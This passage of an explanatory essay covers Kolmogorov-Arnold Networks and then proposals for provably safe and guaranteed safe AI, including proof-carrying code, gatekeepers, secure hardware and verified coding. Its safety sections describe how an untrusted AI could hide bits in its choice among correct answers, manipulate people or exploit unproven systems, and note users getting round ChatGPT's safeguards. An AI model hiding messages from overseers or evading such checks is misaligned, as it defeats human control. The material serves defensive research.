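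They also proved that if a function has a KAN representation with sufficiently smooth curves, the error of cubic splines is at most C/G⁴, where C is a constant for that representation. Doubling G, the number of intervals, divides this bound by 16, however many inputs the function has. The usual estimate for cubic pieces fitted directly to d inputs is an error proportional to 1/N^(4/d) for N parameters. For 100 inputs, halving that error would take about 34 million times as many parameters, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Under the KAN theorem, it would take 19% more. However, C may depend on the number of inputs, a question the researchers left for later work.

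### From curves to a formula

In the paper's worked example, a researcher has data from exp(sin(πx) + y²) but doesn't know the formula. She trains a [2, 5, 1] KAN with a penalty that favours a few active curves over many. The program then removes every neuron whose incoming curves, or outgoing curves, all have an average size below 0.01. This removes four of the five middle neurons and leaves three curves that look like a sine wave, a parabola and an exponential.

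She then replaces each curve with the function it resembles. For the sine, the program finds the numbers a, b, c and d that make c sin(ax + b) + d fit best. She trains these numbers further, and if the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, she can be confident of the formula. Here the program printed 1.0e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

Liu and colleagues contrast KANs with symbolic regression, which they say either succeeds or fails without showing anything useful along the way. That is unfair to the second version of AI Feynman, which returns a range of formulas. But a KAN's splines can fit a curve that has no short formula, and a person can still inspect them.

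### Fitting functions and solving an equation

The first test used five functions with known smooth KAN representations, including one with 100 variables. The KANs' error fell almost as fast as the theorem predicts, while the MLPs' error fell slowly and soon leveled off. The second test used 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, for which nobody knew a KAN representation. The best KAN beat the best MLP on all of them. On a Bessel function of the second kind, the KAN's typical error was 0.000015 and the MLP's was 0.000345.

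On 27 equations from the Feynman lectures, KANs and MLPs did about equally well on average. Liu and colleagues suspect that these equations are too simple for KANs to show an advantage. One result was still instructive. In special relativity, two velocities u and v, as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). The researchers built a KAN for this by hand, with five layers of curves. Automatic pruning left only two, which at first seemed too few. But the formula also equals

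tanh(artanh u + artanh v),

which needs just two layers. Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and use it because rapidities simply add. Two velocities of 0.5 have rapidities of 0.549 each, and tanh 1.099 is 0.8, the same as 1/1.25.

The researchers also solved a Poisson equation, the type that gives the electric potential around a set of charges. A KAN with about 100 parameters had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for an MLP with about 10,000 parameters. They point out that the comparison might be unfair to MLPs because the true solution, sin(πx) sin(πy²), is a formula that suits KANs.

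### Knots and trapped electrons

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however you bend the loop without cutting it. Google DeepMind had earlier trained an MLP to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others, and mathematicians used the result to find and prove a new theorem. Liu and colleagues repeated the task with a [17, 1, 14] KAN, which has 31 curves.

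| Predictor of the signature | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's MLP | about 300,000 | 78.0% |
| KAN | about 200 | 81.6% |
| Small MLP | 60 | 80% |
| Formula found by mathematicians | none | 83.1% |

A Georgia Tech laboratory trained the small MLP soon after the first version of the paper appeared. Liu and colleagues added the result to their paper and welcomed it as a sign that such discoveries need little computing power. The result also shows that most of the saving came from the problem being simple rather than from the KAN.

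A plot of the KAN showed which inputs it used. The strongest curve belonged to μᵣ, the real part of a geometric quantity called the meridional translation, whereas DeepMind's analysis had pointed to the imaginary part, μᵢ. To check this, the researchers trained networks on one input at a time. Accuracy was 65.0% with μᵣ and 43.8% with μᵢ.

Extracting a formula took more help. The mathematicians had arrived at λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²), where λ is another geometric quantity, the longitudinal translation. The most accurate formula from a KAN scored 84.0%, but it nests sines, tangents and exponentials over several lines and explains nothing. When the researchers assumed that the answer was a ratio of polynomials, they obtained

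4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²),

which resembles the mathematicians' formula and scored 82.8%. They also trained 200 KANs to find relations among all 18 invariants without being told which one to predict. These found three relations, all of them known already.

The physics problem was Anderson localization, in which irregularities in a material trap its electrons. In some models of materials, electrons are trapped at certain energies but move freely at others, and physicists want a formula for the boundary. For one model the known boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ describe the irregularities. The KAN produced

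1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0,

which sorted 99.0% of the electron states correctly. Dividing by 21.06 gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 plus four small terms. A physicist might delete the small terms and round 2.14 to 2, but would have to guess that 2.59 should also be 2.

A harder model has the boundary E + eᵖ − λ cosh p = 0, where p describes how quickly the interactions weaken with distance. The automatic formula was again long and unhelpful. Even after the researchers guessed that p enters through cosh, they got a formula that looked little like the true one. It had λ and cosh p inside the same square, because a KAN that can only add has to build the product λ cosh p out of squares, as in the multiplication example.

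### What KAN 2.0 added

The follow-up paper, *KAN 2.0* (2024), introduced neurons that multiply their inputs. A KAN trained on xy then needs only one of these neurons and a few linear functions, so a reader no longer has to recognise the product from an identity about squares.

It also introduced a compiler that turns a known formula into a KAN. A scientist can start from an approximate law and train the network on data to find what the law leaves out. In one test, the researchers started with the classical kinetic energy, ½v², and trained the network on the motion of a particle close to the speed of light. The learned function changed to the relativistic 1/√(1 − v²) − 1. The automatic search could not identify this function because it covered only simple ones, so the researchers had to assume that the first step was squaring v.

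The paper also returned to conservation laws, using the equation from AI Poincaré 2.0 but with a KAN in place of an MLP. For a mass oscillating in two dimensions, three training runs with different random starting values each gave a different conserved quantity: the energy in one direction, the energy in the other, and the angular momentum.

This dependence on starting values can also make an unnecessary input look important. Given data on relativistic mass, one KAN used only γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), while another also used v/c. To choose between the inputs, the researchers removed each in turn and retrained. The error was 0.000002 with γ alone and 0.00065 with v/c alone, so γ was the better choice.

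*KAN 2.0* corrected a flaw in the original method of reading the plots, which judged a curve's importance by its size. A large curve has no effect on the output if the next layer doesn't use it. For the function (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², the original method rated x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂, although all four matter equally. The new score is calculated backwards from the output and rates all four equally.

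The follow-up also calls the earlier idea of interpretability "somewhat narrow", because it meant little more than extracting formulas. Chemical and biological systems are often too complex for a formula, and knowing which variables matter and which act separately may be enough. A new tool tests for such structure much as AI Feynman did. It also found the correct structure in sufficiently trained MLPs, so this part of interpretability does not require a KAN.

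### Comparisons on equal terms

KANs usually take about ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters. Graphics chips are fast when they apply one function to many numbers, but each connection in a KAN has its own function. Liu and colleagues regard the slow training as an engineering problem that they had not tried hard to solve, and suggest letting groups of connections share a function.

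By the formula in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024), a cubic spline with five intervals takes about 262 arithmetic operations per connection, compared with two in an MLP. The paper compares the two designs at equal numbers of parameters and at equal numbers of operations. The table gives the results for equal parameters.

| Task | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 8 | MLP better on 6 |
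| Images | 8 | MLP better on all |
| Audio | 2 | MLP better on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP better on one, KAN slightly ahead on the other |
| Fitting formulas | 8 | KAN better on 7 |

With equal numbers of operations, the lead on formulas mostly disappeared, and KANs did better on two and worse on one. Yu and colleagues then replaced the MLPs' fixed activation functions with learned splines. These MLPs matched or beat KANs on every formula, but the splines barely helped on images. The advantage on formulas therefore comes mainly from the splines, and placing them on the connections seems to matter much less. Liu and colleagues had asked which of the two changes was more important, but had only preliminary results.

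The two papers also report different results on forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an earlier task when it learns a new one. In the original paper, a KAN learned five separate peaks of a one-variable function in turn without forgetting any, because each adjustment to a spline is local. The researchers doubted whether this would carry over to problems with many inputs. Yu and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. At about 400,000 parameters, the KAN ended with 0% accuracy on the first two groups and 95% on the last, while the MLP scored 74%, 65% and 88% on the three groups.

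Ni and colleagues proved that KANs do not escape the curse of dimensionality in general. They considered all functions of d variables whose derivatives up to order n never exceed 1 in size. To approximate every such function to within an error ε, a KAN needs at least a constant times (ε₀/ε)^(d/4n) parameters, where ε₀ does not depend on d. If n is 1 and ε is a sixteenth of ε₀, this minimum doubles with each additional variable. Liu and colleagues had already accepted that no method can escape the curse for such broad classes, and claimed an advantage only for functions with a smooth KAN representation.

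Ni and colleagues argue that even there the advantage comes from the structure of the functions, since MLPs whose connections match that structure can also avoid the curse of dimensionality. They built KANs for four of the original test functions from the known formulas, then converted them exactly into MLPs whose activation function is the cube of the ReLU. This is possible because a cubic spline is a weighted sum of shifted copies of that function. The test errors were essentially the same, but the MLPs had more parameters if zero weights are counted.

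Training may not find the weights that an exact conversion gives, so Ni and colleagues also trained both kinds of network. KANs did much better when each curved part of a function depended on a single input, as in sin x₁ + sin x₂. Their advantage could shrink sharply when a curved part combined inputs, as in sin(x₁ + x₂), and MLPs with few parameters often did better than KANs on such functions.

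### Where researchers use KANs now

Researchers have used KANs mainly to fit functions and solve differential equations, according to *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025). *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs* (2026) applies KANs, including the version with multiplication, to cosmology, Tegmark's old field. The 2024 results still favour MLPs on images, text and sound, and *Bridging KAN and MLP* (2025) cites those results as a reason to combine the two designs.

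In engineering and materials science, the main attraction of KANs is their small size. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Applied to Materials Property Prediction* (2026) found that KANs had errors similar to those of deep MLPs with a hundred times as many parameters, but on average did worse than random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees. KANs with fewer than 50 parameters rivalled formulas that experts had tuned by hand. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, but the KAN was much smaller and faster to train. An MLP reduced to a similar size was typically slightly less accurate than the KAN.

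KANs have also done well on tabular data. Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, compared KANs with MLPs on 12 classification datasets and found a significant overall advantage for KANs. MLPs won on six of the eight general datasets in the 2024 comparison, but that study held parameters and computing equal, whereas the KANs in the newer one had many more parameters and needed much more computing. A user with a small dataset and ample computing power could reasonably prefer a KAN.

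### Reading a KAN with millions of curves

A person can read a KAN with three curves, and probably one with 31. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a common width for a language model's activations, would have almost 17 million curves. Pruning could greatly reduce this number only if most of the connections were unnecessary, but language probably depends on far more variables than the signature of a knot does.

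Another difficulty, unrelated to size, is knowing what a network's variables mean. In the knot problem, the inputs already had names, so a mathematician could interpret the curve for μᵣ. A curve deep inside a language model would show exactly how one neuron's value affects another's, but not what either value represents. KANs do nothing to prevent superposition, so researchers would still need probes or dictionaries to identify the variables. Even small KANs can be hard to follow. Liu and colleagues note that pruned networks often use fewer neurons for a calculation than people find comfortable, and a reader who doesn't know about rapidity might not understand the two-layer network for adding velocities.

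KANs are more promising for small parts of a system whose inputs already have clear meanings, such as a component that turns a few sensor readings into a control signal. Once a researcher replaces each curve with a known function, the component becomes a formula that people and software can check. Liu and colleagues proposed replacing the MLPs in transformers with KANs, but left open whether tasks such as language modelling have smooth KAN representations and whether training would find them.

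## The argument for provably safe AI

Once a researcher has replaced a small KAN with a formula, software can check the formula for every allowed input. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a similar standard for all powerful AI, which people would run only as code that comes with a machine-checkable proof of its safety. The proposal combines Tegmark's idea of intelligible intelligence with earlier work on the safety of autonomous technology by Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research in California.

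The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Most safety work at the time fine-tuned neural networks to behave more as people want. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this valuable but inadequate, partly because anyone can retrain an openly available model to do harm. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, someone leaked its weights within a week. Tegmark and Omohundro want designs that stay safe even against an AI that is trying to break them. An AI's computations harm people only when they lead to actions in the world, so the proposal also covers the machines an AI could act through.

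### Code, hardware and contracts

The path has three steps:

1. People use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI turns the results into proof-carrying code.
3. Under a global standard, powerful hardware and operating systems run only code that comes with a proof that it meets certain specifications, which are stricter where the risk is greater.

Tegmark and Omohundro call any system that provably meets a formal specification a "provably compliant system". A formal specification is a precise statement, in a logical language, of what the system must do. The system can consist of hardware, software, social arrangements or a mixture. Proof-carrying code is the software version. The computer scientist George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for modest purposes, such as proving that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Provably compliant hardware could be a lock that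 opens only for the right key, or a graphics chip that won't run code without a proof.

A provable contract is secure hardware that checks whether an action meets a specification before allowing it. It could control a drone, a factory or a laboratory machine. It is supposed to make violations physically impossible, whereas courts punish violations of ordinary contracts after they happen. Meta-contracts govern how people create and change other contracts, for example by a vote.

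To show how these parts would work together, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to plan a biological attack. The group would fail at every stage because the AI would not produce the design, the data centre would not run an uncertified program, and the DNA synthesizer would not operate without a proof of safety.

### Whether an adversary finds every flaw

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a malicious AGI will very likely find and exploit a weakness in any system that has no proof of safety. People already exploit weaknesses in systems that experts have tested carefully. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a later paper with Tegmark and Omohundro among its 17 co-authors, points out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

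But a weakness can exist even if nobody can find it. Suppose a door opens for a secret key of 256 random bits. Nobody can prove that a stranger will never open it, because the stranger might guess the key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and a superintelligence would be no more likely than anyone else to get a given guess right. A computer trying a billion billion keys every second would typically need more than 10⁵⁰ years.

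Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this kind of security too, since many of their provable contracts would check cryptographic signatures. Cryptographers can prove most such systems secure only by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. Omohundro acknowledges this and notes that some methods avoid the assumption but are less convenient. The claim about adversaries is therefore reasonable for ordinary software, in which human hackers regularly find flaws, but it does not hold for every system without a proof.

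### What Gödel's theorem contributes

Tegmark and Omohundro support their argument with the completeness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. It applies to first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. If a statement is true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from them. So if a safety property has no proof, it fails in at least one such situation. Computers have a finite number of states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that there must be a way to violate the property.

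For a finite machine, you can see why without the theorem. Take a 64-bit counter that starts at 0, goes up by 2 at every step, and returns to 0 when it runs out of room. The safety property is that it never shows 7. One way to prove this is to list every number the counter shows and check that 7 is not among them. If 7 were reachable, the list would include it, so the check either proves the property or finds the violation.

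That list has about nine billion billion entries. A much shorter proof uses the fact that the counter starts at an even number and every step keeps it even. But Gödel's theorem doesn't guarantee that a short proof exists. The number of possible states doubles with every extra bit of memory, so a proof that lists them all may exist but be too long for anyone to write down. If engineers have failed to find a proof, the system may be flawed, or it may be safe but have no proof short enough to find. A flaw may also take an attacker too long to find.

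Omohundro answers that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems. They can design systems so that short proofs exist, as the designer of the counter did by choosing steps of 2. This is a good answer for new software and hardware, but it doesn't help with a trained neural network, because nobody designed its weights to make a proof easy.

The theorem also applies only to a mathematical description of the machine. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring cells. The logical description of a memory chip doesn't include this effect, so a proof based on it could be correct and still not protect a program on a vulnerable chip. Omohundro himself uses Rowhammer as an example, and argues that engineers should model the physics of the chip and prove that their programs never produce the dangerous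 access patterns. That deals with a known effect, but a more intelligent adversary might find one that nobody has put into the model.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so finding a proof can be extremely hard. Checking one only requires confirming that each step follows the rules. The checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

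This difference lets people use the work of an AI they do not trust. In the 2023 proposal, the AI may write the program and the proof but not the checker. People only have to understand the checker and the specification, however long or strange the proof is.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at finding proofs because it could divide a hard problem into parts. If a proof requires 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations to search. If it splits into two independent halves with 20 choices each, there are only about 2.1 million. This expectation has held up well so far. Ammann (2025), who co-wrote the 2024 paper, reported in a defence of it, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. The vericoding benchmark tests the same ability on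 programs.

Proofs about neural networks themselves are much harder. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests software with random inputs. He added that proofs are irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, and rounding errors do cause bugs in AI models. Omohundro agrees that direct verification is unlikely to be practical for transformers. Gross and colleagues had already found that shorter proofs about very small transformers gave weaker guarantees.

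An untrusted AI could also hide a message in a correct answer. If 1,024 programs all meet the specification, its choice among them can carry ten bits. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that no other answer meets the specification. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Most programs can be written in many ways, so this would rarely work for software without a very strict specification. When uniqueness is too strict a requirement, she suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

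### What "safe" means for a DNA machine

A proof guarantees only what its specification states. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of writing specifications, with help from AI, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to specify something like "don't harm humans". They recommend starting with easier cases, such as the requirement that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, which they say is simple to specify. This specification rules out breaking in, but not tricking an employee into revealing a password.

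The DNA synthesis machine is a harder case. Hatfield-Dodds understood the proposal to require the machine to prove each sequence safe for humans, and said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Andrew Dickson, whose criticisms Ammann quotes and answers, argued that predicting a new sequence's effects would require simulating entire human bodies for years. He compared this with a leading simulation from 2022, which covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, deliberately simple cell.

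Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed such a thing. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the specification would require the machine to make only sequences on that list. Comparing a request with a list requires no biology. The proof would have to show that the machine makes this comparison correctly and that nobody can bypass it by changing the program or tampering with the device.

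The reply makes the machine much more plausible, but it also changes what "safe" means. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the proof will still be valid. Researchers who want something new will have to wait for the board's decision. The critics also had some reason for their interpretation. The 2023 paper describes an AI that would only produce biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans", which is hard to read as a reference to a list of approved sequences.

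Ammann proposes a middle position, in which scientists would use a deliberately cautious model that rejects every sequence it cannot show to be harmless, including some useful medical ones. This requires much less knowledge than predicting exactly what happens in a body, but the model must still catch every dangerous case. Ammann accepts that the wider system of defences she would build around it is too hard for current methods.

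Software raises a similar problem. Engineers can prove that a program does what its specification requires, and even that attackers cannot change what it does. It is much harder to prove that the program will not damage other systems. For example, it might send a server a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug. To rule that out, the proof would need an accurate description of the server and of every other system the program might contact.

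### Moving learned knowledge into code

The second step of the path depends on AI turning what a neural network has learned into ordinary software. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the advantage of neural networks is in learning, because the loss shows which way to change each weight, while a search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. Once training is over, they say, the network is just one way of doing a calculation that efficient software could also do. They therefore expect the software to perform at least as well, and cite simple tasks, such as estimating values between known data points, on which older methods beat neural networks.

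A network already runs as code, but that code contains billions of numbers with no stated meaning, so a prover can't work with it. For verification, the conversion has to produce code with recognizable variables and steps. MIPS produced such code for some small tasks, but this is little evidence that the method would work on networks that translate languages or write essays.

Tegmark and Omohundro offer two ways to do this on a larger scale. An AI could write down what it knows, or a second AI with full access to the first one's weights could extract the knowledge through automated mechanistic interpretability. They concede that the first method may only work for systems already at the level of AGI, and that some researchers think this would be too late.

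Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will ever match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He would happily use the software where it does, but he expects developers would keep running neural networks for everything else, and someone would still have to deal with the networks' risks. Even if converting a network into code is imperfect, the code need not be dangerous, because the proof is about the code. But no one has yet tested on a large network whether the conversion loses anything.

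### Hardware that runs only proved code

Some of the proposed hardware resembles existing products, such as the Secure Enclave, a separate part of the chip in Apple's devices that stores secret keys. Provably compliant hardware would also check a program's proof before running it, and store the result to avoid repeating the check. If sensors detected an attempt to open the device, the chip would erase its keys, which is called zeroisation.

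The same hardware could restrict where and when an AI runs. A chip might work only in certain places or stop working on a fixed date. It might also need a steady supply of digital tokens. A regulator could then shut down every AI that depends on the tokens by no longer issuing them.

Dickson objected that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes their actual machine, which might have a manufacturing fault or a secret back door. The 2023 paper itself describes a hidden capacitor in a chip that gradually charges when a program uses a rare instruction, and eventually opens a back door. Ammann answers that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular device, but accepts that users must also be confident that no one has tampered with the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection among the unsolved problems, and admit that attackers could use zeroisation to deliberately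 disable a device.

The plan also requires every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to take part. Tegmark and Omohundro compare it to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically. The chips that people already own do not check proofs, and controls on data centres would miss models small enough to run on cheap computers. Omohundro pointed out in 2024 that Llama 3.1 8B, a small openly available language model, could run on a $90 computer.

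Secure hardware could do a lot of good without controlling every AI. If a laboratory machine makes only approved sequences, it doesn't matter whether the request comes from a person, a large model or a small one. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms first, then the chips and factories behind AI. Those first measures depend least on worldwide agreement about AI.

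### Whether it is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro draw two conclusions from these steps without clearly separating them. The first is that proof is the only guaranteed way to control superintelligent AI, which is almost true by definition because they count only proofs as guarantees. The second is that their approach is probably the only way to avoid existential risk, which is true only if every method without a proof would fail.

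Their reason is that an intelligent adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs, but cannot prove a falsehood. Yet people have made many things safe without proofs. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while fewer than 0.4% of modern bridges fail per decade. The difference came from a better theoretical understanding of engineering. Bridges do not usually face an intelligent attacker looking for weaknesses in the design, so the comparison is limited. But an attacker could also study the assumptions behind a proof, and could exploit a false assumption as well as a flaw in the design.

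Omohundro replied to Hatfield-Dodds that formal methods do not make safety easy, but that a complex system with no proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. That is a good reason to invest in proofs, which Hatfield-Dodds also supports as one of several approaches. He objects to exaggerating what proofs can do. For many dangers, he would rather researchers listed specific threats and asked why each one would or would not happen.

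### Guaranteed safe AI

A group led by David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Joar Skalse, of Oxford, made the proposal broader and its claims weaker. The group, which included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, defined a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, each with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows how far the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

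| | Tegmark and Omohundro | Dalrymple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people run | Proof-carrying code, which will generally not be a neural network | Any AI system, including one that nobody can interpret, if the verifier can vouch for it or its outputs |
| Kind of guarantee | A proof that the specification holds | A proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computing |
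| Description of the world | Precise formal models | Models of varying rigour that include uncertainty |

The 2023 paper had listed proofs about probabilities as a research problem. In the 2024 framework, they became an accepted form of guarantee. Suppose there is a chance of at most ε that the world model is wrong at any given step, and that a proof covers n steps. Then the system should stay safe with a probability of at least

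(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1%, the probability is at least 90% over 100 steps, but only 37% over 1,000. Because the guarantee weakens over longer periods, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited time, then either renewing the check or shutting it down.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which means having no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. At level 1, the model is a simulator that nobody can interpret. At level 3, human experts have checked all of its claims about cause and effect. At level 4, researchers have proved that it agrees with the laws of physics, and the paper cites Tegmark and Omohundro for this approach. Even perfect knowledge of those laws would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, also depends on the state of human cells, which scientists have to measure.

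Some parts of the world, especially people, are too complicated to predict. A model can instead list everything a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the AI is safe in each case. A model for a self-driving car might assume only that a pedestrian moves below a certain speed, in any direction. Ammann calls this kind of model a sound overapproximation. It may be vague, but the outcomes it allows must always include the true one. For example, a model that predicts only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful for safety if the prediction is correct.

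Hatfield-Dodds objected that this only moves the problem, since someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Both points are fair, because experts can criticise an explicit assumption but cannot prove that it is true.

Dickson thought that advocates were promising failure rates of 0% in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the 2024 framework only requires a limit on the probability of failure. Dickson's reading fits the 2023 paper better, since it promises control "no matter how superintelligent an AI is". He also argued that even limiting the chance of producing something dangerous to 1% would be of little use. That depends on whether an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance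 of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. With a limit of one in a billion per attempt, a million attempts would have a chance of about 0.1%. A small enough limit can therefore be useful if the attacker cannot make the world model wrong.

### Gatekeepers around unverified models

The most important change is that the proof covers the AI's actions rather than the AI itself. Omohundro now emphasizes gatekeepers, which are simple verified programs between an AI and the outside world. The AI, which may be a neural network that nobody understands, proposes an action together with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. The 2023 paper mentioned that inscrutable systems could supply such proofs, but its summary described a future in which people deploy AGI only as proof-carrying code. With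 gatekeepers, developers no longer have to extract the network's knowledge before using it.

Ammann describes one version, called the black-box simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller takes over when necessary. The gatekeeper checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the AI's next step or two, so it does not have to evaluate the AI's whole plan.

Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a wall 60 metres away, and the backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres. The AI's next command would accelerate the car to 24 metres per second over one second. The car would travel 22 metres in that second, leaving 38, but stopping from the new speed takes almost 58. The gatekeeper therefore blocks the command, and the backup controller brakes while there is still room to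 stop. This calculation requires an accurate model of the brakes and the road, but no understanding of the AI.

Engineers already use formal methods to verify parts of larger systems. In 2015, researchers verified part of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, but they assumed that aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. Dickson gave a similar example from the Perseverance mission to Mars, where engineers verified the landing software but not the landing itself. Both cases support the claim that verified components are useful, as well as Dickson's point that the proofs do not cover everything that might go wrong.

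Hatfield-Dodds also argued that people cannot keep AI safe by using it only as a tool. Someone can turn the tool into an agent with a simple loop: ask it for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and repeat. Omohundro replied that the robot should have a gatekeeper, which would check actions whether they came from a tool or an agent. This works for robots that have one, but it does not stop someone from building a robot without one. The proposal has the same problem with existing chips.

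### What the defenders claimed in 2025

Ammann claims that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment, not that it will solve the whole problem. She thinks it suits fields with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is intended for AI that could help people do large-scale harm but could not discover and exploit new physical principles in simulation. This is a significant retreat from the claim that proofs would control any superintelligence, but a reasonable one, because an AI that knew more physics than its gatekeeper's designers might find an action whose effects their model left out.

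One critic, commenting on Ammann's post, called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations of this kind were feasible. The commenter approved of her plan to monitor running systems and switch to a backup if the world stops matching the model, but argued that a real guarantee would make this pointless. Monitoring does make sense when a guarantee depends on a model, because the model may be wrong. But the objection is fair to the extent that the word "guaranteed" leads people to expect more than that.

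Ammann had said that the approach was meant for AI systems that might be able to manipulate people. Another commenter asked how a specification could forbid this and how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A containment system can limit what such an AI tells people, for example by allowing only answers that come with a proof, but this rules out most conversation. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that an owner could require an AGI never to lie, but a gatekeeper can enforce this only if someone specifies what counts as a lie. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots because she thinks natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety.

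## Testing the proposal on real software

Specifying what an ordinary program should do is often much easier than specifying what makes a conversation safe. Since 2024, Tegmark and his collaborators have tested how often language models can write or verify such programs, beginning with short exercises. In 2026, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation helped start a project to verify the encryption in the messaging app Signal. The results are evidence about two premises of the 2023 proposal, that AI can find the proofs and that people can write the specifications.

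### Adding two bit strings

Bursuc and colleagues contrast vericoding, in which a language model writes both a program and its proof, with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from a plain-language description, with no proof about the result. Their first example is a program that adds two binary numbers, a task for which Michaud and colleagues had to write the Dafny proof by hand.

The specification starts with two definitions. A bit string is a list that contains only 0s and 1s. The value of an empty list is 0, and the value of any other list is its first item plus twice the value of the rest. The smallest digit therefore comes first, so [1, 1, 0] stands for 3 and [0, 1, 1] for 6. The program takes two bit strings, v₁ and v₂, and must return a list r that meets two conditions:

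- r is a bit string.
- value(r) = value(v₁) + value(v₂).

For 3 and 6, [1, 0, 0, 1] is a correct answer because its value is 9. So is [1, 0, 0, 1, 0], since the specification does not limit the length of the list. It also contains nothing about carrying, so the model has to choose a method. The obvious one is to work through the digits with a carry bit, as the program from MIPS did.

The proof has to cover every pair of bit strings, however long. The usual way is to find an invariant, a statement that stays true after every step of the program's loop. Here, after i digits,

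value of the digits written + carry × 2ⁱ = value of the first i digits of v₁ + value of the first i digits of v₂.

When the program adds 3 and 6, it has written [1, 0] after two digits and carries 1, so the left side is 1 + 4 and the right side is 3 + 2. At each step the program adds two digits and the previous carry, then writes s and carries c, where s + 2c is the sum. Both sides of the equation therefore grow by the same amount. When the digits run out, the program writes the last carry as a final digit, and the equation becomes the second condition of the specification.

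How a proof is checked depends on the language. Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust programs) pass most of the logic to an automatic solver, and the author mainly supplies hints such as the invariant. In Lean, which many mathematicians use, the author builds the proof with commands called tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, describes the main obstacle as syntax in Dafny and Verus and as the search for a proof in Lean.

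### A specification that an empty list satisfies

One of the Lean tasks was supposed to ask for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Given [5, 3, 5], it should return [3, 5]. The specification required the result to be in order, and it also required the following for every number x:

x is in the result if and only if x is in the original list and occurs exactly once in the result.

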